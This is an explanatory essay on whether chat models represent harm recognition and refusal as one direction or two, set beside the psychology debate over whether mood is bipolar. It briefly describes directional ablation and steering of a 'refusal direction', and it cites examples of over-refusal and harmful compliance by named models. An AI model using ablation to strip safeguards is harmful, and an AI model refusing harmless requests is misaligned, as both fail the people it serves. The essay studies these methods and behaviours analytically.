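# Do language models encode harm recognition and refusal as one axis or two?

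## What is being asked, and the tools used to answer it

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer users' requests and refuse those that could do harm. A refusal is usually a stock apology followed by "I cannot help with that". To refuse the right requests, a model needs some way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The question is whether it uses a single internal quantity for both tasks, running from "harmful, refuse" to "harmless, comply", or separate quantities for recognizing harm and for refusing.

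Language models commonly err by refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, or by answering harmful ones, which is called harmful compliance. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open models, gives examples of both. When a user asked for help setting up a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech, Meta's small open model Llama-3-8B replied that it could not create such a site. Another prompt asked for reasons why pregnant women should have their partners make decisions for them, and DeepSeek-R1-7B answered with a structured list of benefits.

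A transcript shows whether a model refused a request, but not whether it judged the request harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates over-refusal with the prompt "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. A model that refuses may have registered the request as violent, or it may have registered it as harmless and refused anyway because of the word "kill". Harmful compliance is similarly ambiguous. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that failed to recognise harm from one that recognised it but did not refuse. The remedies would differ, since the second model already recognises the harm.

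"Think" and "recognise" are shorthand. In these experiments, a model recognises harm if its internal activity differs reliably between harmful and harmless requests. This definition does not assume that the model experiences anything.

### Directions in the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a channel through which the layers of the network communicate, and call it the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in:

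new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. The residual stream vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. No single entry is special, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for directions, which are vectors of length one, and use the projection of the stream onto a direction as a measure of a concept's strength.

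Researchers also have to choose which token to examine. Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. Each token can draw on everything before it, so the last token of the request and the last token of the template both have access to the whole request, but the model's activations at those two tokens may carry different information.

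The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means: average the activations on one set of prompts, subtract the average on another set, and scale the result to length one. Imagine a residual stream with only two entries, in which the first happens to track harm and the second refusal. (No real model is so obliging.) Requests that are harmful and refused sit at (4, 3), requests that are harmless and answered at (0, 0). The difference in means is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.8, 0.6). The four tools that recur throughout this research look like this in the toy model:

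- **Cosine similarity** measures the angle between two directions. It is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The direction (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 with the pure harm axis (1, 0) and 0.6 with the pure refusal axis (0, 1).
- **A probe** is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from activations. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the products up and checks the total against a cut-off. Its weights also define a direction.
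- **Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 5 × (0.8, 0.6) to the harmless request at (0, 0) moves it to (4, 3), where the harmful ones are.
- **Directional ablation** removes the component along a direction *r*, turning *x* into *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*. A request at (4, 0) has a component of 3.2 along (0.8, 0.6), and after ablation it sits at (1.44, −1.92), which has none.

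Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe detects a correlation, so it can succeed on activations that have no effect on the output. They add that a probe finds only concepts for which somebody has prepared well-labelled data. Steering and ablation do test for effects, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods, that steering along a direction that mixes two concepts changes both. The toy direction mixes two concepts in this way.

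### Three accounts and what they predict

On the **one-axis account**, harm recognition and refusal are two readings of a single dimension with opposite ends. Its main support is the 2024 finding that a single direction controls refusal in many models. On the **two-dimension account**, harm recognition and refusal can vary independently, so a request can be high on harm and low on refusal, or the reverse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes this view.

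The **sequence account** also holds that harm recognition and refusal are distinct, but adds that recognition comes first and causes refusal when it crosses a threshold, which context can move. Weng and colleagues' "recognition-to-writing pathway" is one version of this account.

Signal detection theory, which models an observer deciding whether a signal is present, gives the threshold a precise meaning. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusal. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, and let z convert a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

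d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. c is the threshold for refusing, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily. Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, so d′ is about 2 and c is about 0. A stricter system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) then raises those rates to 98% and 50%. d′ is still about 2, but c has fallen to about −1. The model now refuses more requests of both kinds but is no better at telling them apart.

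A shift in c does not prove that the threshold is separate from the sense of harm. A system prompt that made every request register as more harmful by the same amount would produce exactly the same four percentages as one that lowered the threshold. We can distinguish the two only by examining the activations.

All three accounts agree about well-behaved prompts and part ways on the failures and on interventions.

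| | One axis | Two dimensions | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | Harmful end | High harm, high refusal | High harm, over the threshold |
| Harmful, answered | Towards the harmless end, near other answered prompts | High harm, low refusal | Harm registered, but under the threshold in force |
| Harmless, refused | Towards the harmful end, near other refused prompts | Low harm, high refusal | Little harm registered, but the threshold is lower still |
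| Harmless, answered | Harmless end | Low harm, low refusal | Low harm, under the threshold |
| Cosine between harm and refusal directions | Near 1 | Well below 1; near 0 if fully separate | Below 1, not necessarily near 0 |
| Adding the harm direction | Harm judgement and refusal both rise | Harm judgement rises; refusal need not | Harm judgement rises, and refusal follows |
| Adding the refusal direction | Both rise | Refusal rises; harm judgement need not | Refusal rises; harm judgement stays put |

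The cosine is probably the weakest of these tests. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) applies the reasoning behind it to questions with no possible answer, arguing that if recognising such a question reused the safety-refusal pathway, the two directions should align. That is reasonable, but noise in the averages pulls a cosine below 1 even when only one true direction exists. Small cosines are also normal in a large space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is nearly perpendicular but still several times what chance would give. The angle also doesn't show whether one direction causally affects the other, since two perpendicular directions can be consecutive steps of one computation.

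Steering is more informative, but if adding the harm direction makes a model refuse, that fits the one-axis account and the sequence account equally well. The asymmetry in the last two rows separates them. On the sequence account, raising the perceived harm raises refusal, while raising refusal leaves the harm judgement unchanged. The architecture gives some reason to expect this. While a model processes a prompt, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so steering applied after the layers where the harm judgement forms cannot change that judgement, although steering applied in an early layer could.

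To see the asymmetry, researchers need a measure of the harm judgement other than refusal. One option is to ask the model. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) has a model rate the harm of a request from 1 to 5 and predict whether it would refuse, then presents the same request in a fresh conversation to see whether it does. The rating is also a model output, and it may depend on how the question is worded.

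### Why ordinary prompt sets cannot decide

Most work in this field starts with two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. For *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) drew 128 harmful instructions from collections written to test safety and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They subtracted a model's average activations on the harmless instructions from its average activations on the harmful ones, and called the resulting candidates refusal directions. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts in such sets and answer nearly all the harmless ones.

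If a model refuses every harmful prompt in a dataset and answers every harmless one, the harm and refusal labels divide the prompts identically. The difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts is then also the difference between refused and answered prompts, so the two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 by construction. Training a probe on one label is likewise the same as training it on the other. A larger sample with the same match or a better classifier can't separate harm from refusal, because the labels never disagree. Zhao and colleagues ask whether the two familiar clusters of activations reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mix of both, or whether harmfulness and refusal are simply the same thing for the model.

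In the toy model, the direction mixes harm and refusal, but the experimenter cannot discover this because steering and ablation both give results that look like those of a single axis. Steering a harmless request from (0, 0) by the full difference adds 4 units of harm and 3 of refusal. Ablating the direction (0.8, 0.6) from a request at (4, 3) removes both, leaving (0, 0).

The name "refusal direction" can be partly defended. Arditi and colleagues chose the vector from many candidate differences in means by how strongly each one changed refusal, which ties it to the behaviour. But if recognising harm leads to refusal, a vector that encoded only harm would change refusal too, so this selection cannot rule it out. Despite the criticism, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still computes its refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, regardless of how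 the model responded to them.

The way out is to collect the failures. Crossing the kind of request with the model's response gives four cells: harmful-refused, harmful-answered, harmless-refused and harmless-answered. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, sort their prompts this way and build a test set with 50 from each cell. (When they look for internal features tied to refusal, however, they compare only harmful-refused with harmless-answered prompts, and that brings the confound straight back.) With all four cells filled, two different contrasts become possible. Let each name stand for the average activation in its cell:

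harm = (harmful-refused + harmful-answered) − (harmless-refused + harmless-answered)

refusal = (harmful-refused + harmless-refused) − (harmful-answered + harmless-answered)

Each side of the harm contrast contains one refused cell and one answered cell, so refusal's contribution to the activations cancels. The refusal contrast cancels harm in the same way. In the toy model, the cells lie at (4, 3), (4, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). The harm contrast is (8, 3) − (0, 3) = (8, 0), and the refusal contrast is (4, 6) − (4, 0) = (0, 6). These contrasts are perpendicular, and each isolates one of the two quantities.

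Now suppose the data come from a one-axis model, whose prompts all lie along (0.8, 0.6) and which refuses any prompt more than 2.5 units out. The harmful prompts it refuses average 5 units, the harmless prompts it refuses 3, the harmful prompts it answers 2, and the harmless prompts it answers 0. The harm contrast is (5 + 2) − (3 + 0) = 4 units, and the refusal contrast is (5 + 3) − (2 + 0) = 6 units. Both point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. The contrasts can therefore indicate either one axis or two, depending on the data, which the two-pile comparison could not do.

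They work only if each combination of harmfulness and response gets equal weight. Suppose the toy model with two separate quantities refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives (4, 2.4). Subtracting the average for accepted prompts from the average for refused ones gives (3.2, 3). The cosine between these differences is 0.98, although harm and refusal are perpendicular in the model. Adding a few failures to many prompts the model handles correctly therefore barely reduces the confound.

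Some cells are also hard to fill. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refuse very few of the prompts in the older over-refusal test sets, so researchers must use newer sets written to provoke such refusals. Many of these prompts contain alarming words, and the harmful requests that a model answers may well be milder or vaguer than those it refuses. A contrast between cells can pick up these differences along with the one it is meant to isolate. The harm labels also come from people, so if a model refuses a prompt labelled harmless because it registered harm, the prompt still counts as harmless in the harm contrast.

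Psychologists have long disputed whether good and bad feelings are opposites or can rise and fall separately, and their experience shows that a pattern in the ratings can come from the questionnaire. A study that asked people about their mood only at weddings and funerals would find that happiness and sadness were perfect opposites, even if they can vary separately. Similarly, harm recognition and refusal look like one axis if the model refuses every harmful prompt in the test set and answers every harmless one. Careless answer scales and noisy ratings can also make a single dimension look like two. Interpretability researchers have a great advantage over psychologists because they can add a vector to a model's activations and run the same prompt again. But they must still score the replies, and a rule that sorts each one into "refused" or "answered" is an answer scale too. The comparison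 is about measurement and doesn't imply that a network stores harm the way a person feels sadness.

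## Mood questionnaires: how one dimension can look like two

Most people think of happiness and sadness as opposites, and so did the first psychologists who studied feelings. Wilhelm Wundt used introspection to arrange his own feelings along dimensions with opposite ends. According to *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect* (Feldman Barrett and Russell, 1998), two pioneers of mood questionnaires, Nowlis and Bradburn, also expected to find opposites, but in their data, how happy a person was did not predict how sad they were.

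For *The Structure of Psychological Well-Being* (Bradburn, 1969), interviewers asked 2,787 adults in American cities and suburbs ten yes-or-no questions about the past few weeks. The questions included whether they had ever felt particularly excited or interested in something, proud of a compliment, too restless to sit still, or very lonely. An earlier pilot study had persuaded Bradburn that positive and negative feelings were "almost completely unrelated", and that well-being was the balance between them.

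By the 1980s this was the dominant view. In 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen published a model of mood with two perpendicular dimensions, Positive Affect and Negative Affect ("affect" is psychologists' word for feelings and moods). Three years later, with Lee Anna Clark, they turned it into a questionnaire of twenty adjectives, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which became a standard instrument.

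Over the next decade their critics showed that a single dimension, badly measured, can produce most of this evidence.

### Factor analysis and the choice of axes

The evidence for two dimensions came mostly from factor analysis. The researcher starts with a table of correlations between questionnaire items. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together along a straight line, −1 means that one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The researcher then assumes that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, produce all the answers. Each item has a loading on each factor, which is the weight of that factor in the item's score. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two items equals the sum, over all the factors, of the products of their loadings. The researcher looks for the smallest number of factors that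 reproduces the table reasonably well.

Suppose moods vary independently in how pleasant they are and how aroused the person is, from sleepy to keyed up. Four words, measured without error, might have the loadings in the first two columns below.

| Word | Pleasantness | Arousal | Factor A | Factor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| alert | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| excited | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
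| tense | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

The correlation between "happy" and "excited" is 1 × 0.71 + 0 × 0.71 = 0.71. Between "excited" and "tense" it is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The last two columns come from turning both axes by 45 degrees, so that one runs through "excited" and the other through "tense". "Happy" and "excited" still correlate at 0.71 × 1 + (−0.71) × 0 = 0.71, "excited" and "tense" still correlate at 0, and the other four correlations are also unchanged. Both sets of axes therefore fit the data equally well, and no amount of data of this kind can distinguish between them.

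The two pairs of columns do suggest different theories, though. In the first pair, good and bad mood are the two ends of one axis. In the second, factor A is pleasant arousal and factor B is unpleasant arousal. Watson and Tellegen labeled these factors "Positive Affect" and "Negative Affect", and a reader who sees those labels will conclude that good and bad moods are independent.

Researchers usually let software choose the rotation. A popular method, varimax, turns the axes until each item loads heavily on as few factors as possible. In practice, this puts the axes through the largest clusters of words on the questionnaire, so the result depends heavily on which words the questionnaire includes. The positive half of the PANAS includes "excited", "enthusiastic", "alert" and "proud", and the negative half includes "nervous", "jittery", "scared" and "upset". Feldman Barrett and Russell point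 out that the positive half leaves out "happy" and "serene", and the negative half leaves out "sad" and "depressed".

The near-zero correlation between the two halves then follows from simple algebra. Write *x* for pleasantness and *y* for arousal, both scaled to a variance of 1. A scale of pleasant, aroused words measures *x* + *y*, and a scale of unpleasant, aroused words measures −*x* + *y*. Their covariance is

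−Var(*x*) + Var(*y*) = −1 + 1 = 0

This holds even if pleasantness and arousal are correlated, because the terms containing both *x* and *y* cancel. In this example, the two scales are uncorrelated even though pleasant and unpleasant are exact opposites (*x* and −*x*).

Feldman Barrett and Russell tested the geometry on 316 students who filled in the PANAS and other mood scales. Pleasantness and arousal accounted for 81% and 90% of the variance in the two PANAS dimensions, once each dimension had been extended to include its own opposite. In the reverse analysis, the PANAS dimensions accounted for 87% of the variance in pleasantness and 82% in arousal, so either pair can describe the other. However, the fit to the ideal 45-degree arrangement was only rough. The positive scale was about 45 degrees from the pleasant end of the pleasantness axis, but the negative scale was only about 20 degrees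 from the unpleasant end. The two scales were therefore about 115 degrees apart, and since a correlation is the cosine of an angle, their expected correlation was −0.42 instead of 0. Yik, Russell and Barrett (1999), in *Structure of self-reported current affect*, compared four rival models of mood and likewise found "huge but not perfect overlap".

Feldman Barrett and Russell also imagine researchers who believe that true positive feeling is tranquillity, and so build a "Positive Affect" scale from words such as "calm" and "relaxed". That scale would be roughly independent of the PANAS scale of the same name.

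Interpretability researchers have the same freedom to choose axes. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane of the residual stream describe the activations in that plane equally well, so a good fit cannot show that "harm" and "refusal" are the axes the model uses. Steering can help researchers choose between pairs of directions.

### Yes-saying and random error

Item choice explains why the two PANAS scales are not opposites, but not why clear opposites such as "happy" and "sad" often correlated only weakly. Meddis in 1972 and Russell in 1979 argued that this was partly due to how mood was measured.

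Some people agree with almost any statement, and others tick low numbers whatever the question. Psychologists call the first habit acquiescence. Let *T* be a person's true position between sad and happy, with a variance of 1, and let *A* be the person's tendency to agree, independent of *T* and with variance *a*². The two ratings are then

happy = *T* + *A*  and  sad = −*T* + *A*

and their correlation is (*a*² − 1)/(*a*² + 1). Without any acquiescence it is −1. If acquiescence varies a quarter as much as mood does, the correlation is −0.6, and if it varies as much as mood, the correlation is 0. A factor analysis of such data would find two factors, but the second would be a style of answering. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the problem, because *A* cancels.

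Random error also weakens correlations. People misread an item, tick the wrong box or hesitate between 3 and 4. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that does not come from such noise. If the errors in two scores are independent,

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Measurement error pulls the observed correlation between two scales toward zero, an effect psychologists call attenuation. If the true correlation is −0.9 and each scale has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be −0.9 × 0.6 = −0.54. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is 0.6 here, recovers the true correlation. Researchers can apply the same correction to the cosine between two noisily estimated directions in a model.

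Green, Goldman and Salovey made the best-known use of this idea in their 1993 paper, "Measurement Error Masks Bipolarity in Affect Ratings". They measured each mood in several response formats and used confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, the researcher specifies beforehand which items reflect which unobserved quantity, then estimates the correlation between those quantities with measurement error removed. In their most striking result, as Feldman Barrett and Russell report it, happiness and sadness scores correlated at −0.25, but the estimated correlation between happiness and sadness themselves, corrected for error, was −0.84.

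Random error is unlikely to explain all of that difference. Under the formula, it could reduce −0.84 to −0.25 only if the typical reliability were 0.25/0.84, or about 0.3, which is very low for a mood scale. Acquiescence, or something else common to both ratings, probably caused much of the difference.

*Culture, gender, and the bipolarity of momentary affect* (Yik, 2007) reports enough data to separate the sources of error. The study reanalysed eight samples totalling 3,084 students, who answered in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. In all but one sample, they rated how they remembered feeling at a specific moment the day before, such as just after breakfast. They rated pleasure and displeasure in three formats: single adjectives, rated from "not at all" to "extremely"; statements to agree or disagree with; and statements rated by how well they described the student.

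Applying the attenuation formula to the first English sample gives the following results. The reliabilities are Yik's alpha coefficients, which estimate a scale's reliability from how well its items agree with each other.

| Format | Observed correlation | Reliabilities | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | −0.55 | 0.83, 0.86 | −0.65 |
| Agree or disagree | −0.79 | 0.89, 0.88 | −0.89 |
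| Describes me | −0.75 | 0.78, 0.89 | −0.90 |

Yik's estimate for this sample was −0.89, from a confirmatory factor analysis of all three formats together. The simple correction reaches that value in the two statement formats but falls well short of it in the adjective format. The same people were describing the same mood, so the shortfall must come mostly from the adjective format. Alpha can't detect this distortion, because a distortion that affects every item on a scale alike makes the items agree more closely.

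Correcting for error does not bring every pair of mood scales close to a correlation of −1. Feldman Barrett and Russell obtained −0.93 for pleasant and unpleasant feelings, but the same kind of analysis gave much weaker correlations between the two PANAS dimensions. Tellegen, Watson and Clark found −0.43 in 1994 when they controlled for acquiescence, and other groups' corrected estimates were −0.44 and −0.58.

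### The answer scale

A mood questionnaire might ask, "How happy are you, from not at all to extremely?" If "not at all happy" covers everyone from the indifferent to the miserable, the scale records only half of the range from sad to happy. Russell and Carroll (1999), in *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, showed that this alone can make perfect opposites look only moderately related. Earlier researchers had wrongly assumed that a bipolar dimension always implies the same correlation between its two ends.

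Let *X* be a person's mood at one moment, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 (neutral) and standard deviation 1. A scale that runs from neutral upwards in each direction records two scores:

*P* = max(*X*, 0)  and  *N* = max(−*X*, 0)

*P* and *N* both depend only on *X*. Someone at *X* = 1.5 gets *P* = 1.5 and *N* = 0, and someone at *X* = −1 gets *P* = 0 and *N* = 1.

We need the means, variances and covariance of *P* and *N* to find their correlation. The mean of *P* is the integral of *x*φ(*x*) from 0 to infinity, where φ is the standard normal density. Because the derivative of −φ(*x*) is *x*φ(*x*), the integral equals φ(0) = 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. By symmetry, *N* has the same mean.

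For the variance, note that *X*² averages 1 and that half of this comes from the positive side, so *P*² averages ½. Subtracting the square of the mean gives

Var(*P*) = Var(*N*) = ½ − 1/(2π) = (π − 1)/(2π) ≈ 0.34

One of the two scores is always zero, so the product *PN* is always zero too. The covariance is therefore

Cov(*P*, *N*) = 0 − 1/(2π) ≈ −0.16

Dividing the covariance by the variance, the factors of 2π cancel:

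*r* = −1/(π − 1) ≈ −0.467

This agrees with Yik's figure of −0.47 for the weakest correlation to expect between error-free opposites. Yik gives the same explanation, that each score is truncated at neutral. On a graph of *N* against *P*, the points form an L along the two axes. A correlation coefficient measures how closely points follow a straight line, so it is weak when they form an L.

The correlation can also be weaker than −0.467. *The Phoenix of Bipolarity* (Russell and Carroll, 1999) lists the conditions behind that figure: a strictly one-sided scale, no measurement error, a normal distribution and an average mood of exactly neutral. The last condition is doubtful for most samples of students. If the average mood is one standard deviation on the happy side of neutral, the same calculation gives −0.40, and at two standard deviations it gives −0.23. Random error, with reliabilities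 of 0.8, weakens these correlations to −0.32 and −0.18. Correlations this weak look like near-independence, and a little acquiescence would bring them even closer to zero.

Factor analysis makes the problem worse. Adding the two scores gives *P* + *N* = |*X*|, the strength of the mood regardless of sign, and subtracting *N* from *P* gives *X*. For a symmetrical distribution, *X* and |*X*| are uncorrelated. In a questionnaire with ten error-free items for *P* and ten for *N*, the first factor would account for 73% of the variance and the second for 27%, and most rules for choosing the number of factors would keep both. The analyst would report two dimensions of mood, although the data contain only one and its absolute value. Russell and Carroll describe independence in such an analysis as an artifact of the format.

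Carroll (2000), in *The psychometrics of a bipolar valence activation model of self-reported affect*, ran the comparison with hot and cold alongside happy and sad, and the bipolar model did well for both pairs. Hot and cold were a good choice because hardly anyone would argue that temperature has two dimensions.

The response format is often ambiguous. A person who ticks "not at all excited" may mean that they feel calm, depressed or nothing in particular. Segura and González-Romá (2003), in *How Do Respondents Construe Ambiguous Response Formats of Affect Items?*, devised a way to find out how people read the format, using their answers to pairs of opposite items to estimate where each response option lies on the underlying scale. Watson and Tellegen, using a similar method, found that people read the same format as two-sided for "happy" and one-sided for "sad". Researchers therefore can't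 tell from the printed questionnaire which correlation to expect.

Some tools for examining neural networks also impose a one-sided format, breaking activations down into features whose strength is zero or positive. If a model had a single axis from harmful to harmless, such a tool could return a "harmful" feature and a "harmless" feature with a correlation far from −1.

Yes-or-no scoring can also make one dimension look like two. Suppose requests vary along a single axis, and people label the top half as harmful while the model refuses the top 16%. The correlation between "harmful" and "refused" is then only 0.44, even without noise, because the two cut-offs differ. The sign of a single axis is that the model refuses none of the requests labelled harmless.

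### Weeks, months and averages

Another difficulty is that Bradburn's questions covered "the past few weeks". Two feelings that are opposites at any one moment can both be common over that period. Someone who was elated on Monday and wretched on Thursday will truthfully say yes to both questions, while someone who had a dull month will say no to both.

With the truncated scores *P* and *N*, this effect can produce even a perfect positive correlation. Suppose that everyone's mood averages out at neutral but that its standard deviation, *s*, differs from person to person. Each person's average positive score over the month is then *s*/√(2π), and so is their average negative score. The two averages therefore correlate at +1 across people, although good and bad mood are opposites at every moment. If people instead differ in their average mood but have the same standard deviation, the correlation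 is negative. Russell and Carroll conclude that any correlation between long-run averages is compatible with a bipolar dimension.

Some psychologists had explained such results by culture, arguing that people in East Asian traditions see good and bad feelings as compatible, while Westerners see them as opposed. Yik cites a study by Scollon and colleagues that separates the two explanations fairly well. Participants in five cultures reported their feelings seven times a day for a week. Moment by moment, pleasant and unpleasant feelings had substantial negative correlations in every group. Some cultural difference did appear in the weekly totals. When the researchers counted how often each person had felt each emotion over the week, the correlation was positive in the Asian samples and about zero in the others.

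Yik's five-language comparison, confined to single moments, gave corrected correlations between −0.80 and −0.91. Yik also identifies a problem with item choice in the earlier work. In one Japanese study, a positive cluster ("proud", "superior" and "top of the world") rose together with a negative cluster ("ashamed", "guilty" and "indebted"). Yik suggests that Japanese respondents may have regarded both clusters as socially undesirable, which would mean that the first cluster was not clearly positive for them.

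Comparisons between chat models can involve the same kind of average. Models that refuse more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. But a correlation between those rates across twenty models is weak evidence about whether any one model uses a single axis for a given request.

### What Watson and Tellegen conceded

Watson and Tellegen replied to Russell and Carroll the same year in *Issues in the dimensional structure of affect* (1999). They accepted that a strictly one-sided format can hide the opposition between some pairs of feelings. They also agreed that self-rated mood includes a bipolar dimension from happy to unhappy, and renamed their own two dimensions "positive activation" and "negative activation" to make clear that arousal was part of both.

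They still argued that opposites such as happy and sad show up as opposites even in uncorrected data from one-sided scales, so format and error can't distort the results as much as Russell and Carroll claimed. They considered two-sided scales unnecessary and undesirable, and they defended ratings of general mood over long periods as no less valid than other long-term measures. They also proposed replacing Russell's circular map of moods with a three-level hierarchy. In *On the Dimensional and Hierarchical Structure of Affect*, Tellegen, Watson and Clark (1999) argued that this hierarchy can contain both a largely bipolar dimension of happiness and sadness and relatively independent dimensions of positive and negative activation.

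Watson and Tellegen recommended the polychoric correlation instead of two-sided scales. This method assumes that a normally distributed quantity, the strength of a feeling, underlies each set of answers, and that people choose an option according to which thresholds their feeling has passed. It then estimates the correlation between the underlying quantities. In the example of two cut-offs on one line, the labels correlate at 0.44, but the method would recover the underlying correlation of 1. Russell and Carroll point out that its weakness is the assumption of normality, which data can refute but never confirm.

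Russell and Carroll recommended two-sided scales for everyday use, but not for testing whether two feelings are opposites. A scale with "sad" at one end and "happy" at the other forces people to answer as if the two were opposites. One-sided scales are necessary for the test, but even perfect opposites can't have a correlation of −1 on them. Nearly all earlier research had required both a one-sided scale and a correlation near −1, which is impossible.

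Russell and Carroll considered the dispute over. They reported that Watson and Tellegen had privately denied ever believing that seeming opposites were independent. Russell and Carroll were plainly sceptical, and quoted a 1997 paper in which Watson and Clark wrote that positive and negative moods were "largely independent of one another". Either way, by 1999 both camps accepted that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are opposites and that mood has at least two dimensions. Much of their disagreement had been about the meaning of "positive affect".

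In 1994 Tellegen, Watson and Clark proposed that correlations from −1 to −0.71 indicate opposites and those from −0.70 to 0 indicate independence. By that standard, Russell and Carroll's perfect opposites, which correlate at −0.467, would count as independent. Russell and Carroll argued that no fixed cut-off can work, and that researchers must first calculate what a single dimension would produce with their items, format and error, then compare the data with that. Similarly, a cosine of 0.6 between a harm direction and a refusal direction means little until someone has calculated what one axis would give with the same prompts and noise level.

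The rule also guards against mistaking two dimensions for one. Yik treats any corrected correlation between −0.47 and −1 as consistent with a single dimension. This is correct, but two separate quantities that happen to correlate at −0.6 would also pass. The PANAS scales fall inside the range on one estimate (−0.58), though nobody now thinks they are opposites. Yik's case is convincing because the corrected values cluster around −0.9, far from the weak end of the range.

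In Replication Index's *The Relationship between Positive Affect and Negative Affect* (2023), a former researcher in the field still called the question unresolved. The truncation model predicts that nobody feels happy and sad at the same moment, because *P* and *N* are never both above zero. Testing this prediction doesn't require a correlation, and psychologists went on to look for people who feel both at once.

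## Feeling happy and sad at once: evidence that does not rest on correlations

Clear cases of people feeling happy and sad at the same moment would be stronger evidence against a single bipolar dimension than any number of weak correlations. In *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) looked for such cases in situations likely to produce mixed feelings.

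### Three bittersweet situations

The first study took place at a cinema in Columbus, Ohio, that was showing *Life Is Beautiful*, a film about a father who uses comedy to hide the truth of a concentration camp from his son. Seventy people filled in a short questionnaire on the way in, and 107 others did so on the way out. In the second study, first-year students at Ohio State University answered as they handed in their dormitory keys in June, and a comparison group answered on an ordinary day in November. The third study compared new graduates of the University of Chicago, who had just returned their caps and gowns, with undergraduates on an ordinary day in July.

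Larsen and colleagues took their answer format from Russell and Carroll, who held the bipolar view. Russell and Carroll had objected that many people read the low end of a "happy" scale as sad, so someone with only one feeling may still tick a number above zero on both scales. They proposed first asking "Do you feel happy?", and asking how happy only if the answer was yes. In their own data, 11% of people asked this way reported being both happy and sad. The new questionnaire also covered other pairs of opposites. The table gives the percentage of people who said yes to both words in each pair.

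| Pair | Before film | After film | November day | Moving out | July day | Graduation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, sad | 10 | 44 | 16 | 54 | 20 | 50 |
| Calm, tense | 9 | 12 | 22 | 17 | 33 | 21 |
| Relaxed, stressed | 19 | 9 | 38 | 20 | 33 | 23 |
| Excited, depressed | 4 | 7 | 13 | 18 | 8 | 14 |

The lower three rows are the control. If the film had made people more inclined to say yes, or more careless, all the rows should have risen, but only the happy and sad row rose significantly.

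These reports are noisy, though. On an ordinary day in November, 38% of students said they were both relaxed and stressed, which a strict bipolar view also rules out. So a few people reporting opposite feelings prove little, and the evidence is the jump from 16% to 54%.

Correlations alone would have been confusing. After the film, happiness and sadness correlated at −0.43, close to the −0.47 expected for perfect opposites under Russell and Carroll's truncation argument, even though 44% of the audience reported feeling both. The correlation was −0.02 on moving-out day and −0.16 at graduation.

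Some details fit less well. The order of the questions affected the answers. After the film, 54% reported both feelings if "sad" came first and 35% if "happy" came first, while at graduation the effect was reversed (36% and 64%). Students moving out also rated themselves no more "bittersweet" than students in November. Larsen and colleagues suspected that some didn't know the word, and when they later asked 51 Ohio State freshmen to define it, about a quarter got it wrong.

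The most awkward result is for "pleased" and "displeased", which only the cinema study included. They are close in meaning to "happy" and "sad", yet only 8% of people leaving the film said yes to both. The suggested explanation is that some people used those two words to rate the film. That may be right, but it would mean that people asked about their feelings sometimes judge the situation instead, and supporters of the bipolar view say the same about "happy" and "sad".

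### The evaluative space model

Larsen and colleagues were testing the evaluative space model, which John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed in 1994. In this model, one system responds to benefits (positivity) and a partly separate one responds to threats (negativity). Positivity favours approach and negativity favours avoidance, but one may rise as the other falls, one may change alone, or both may rise or fall together.

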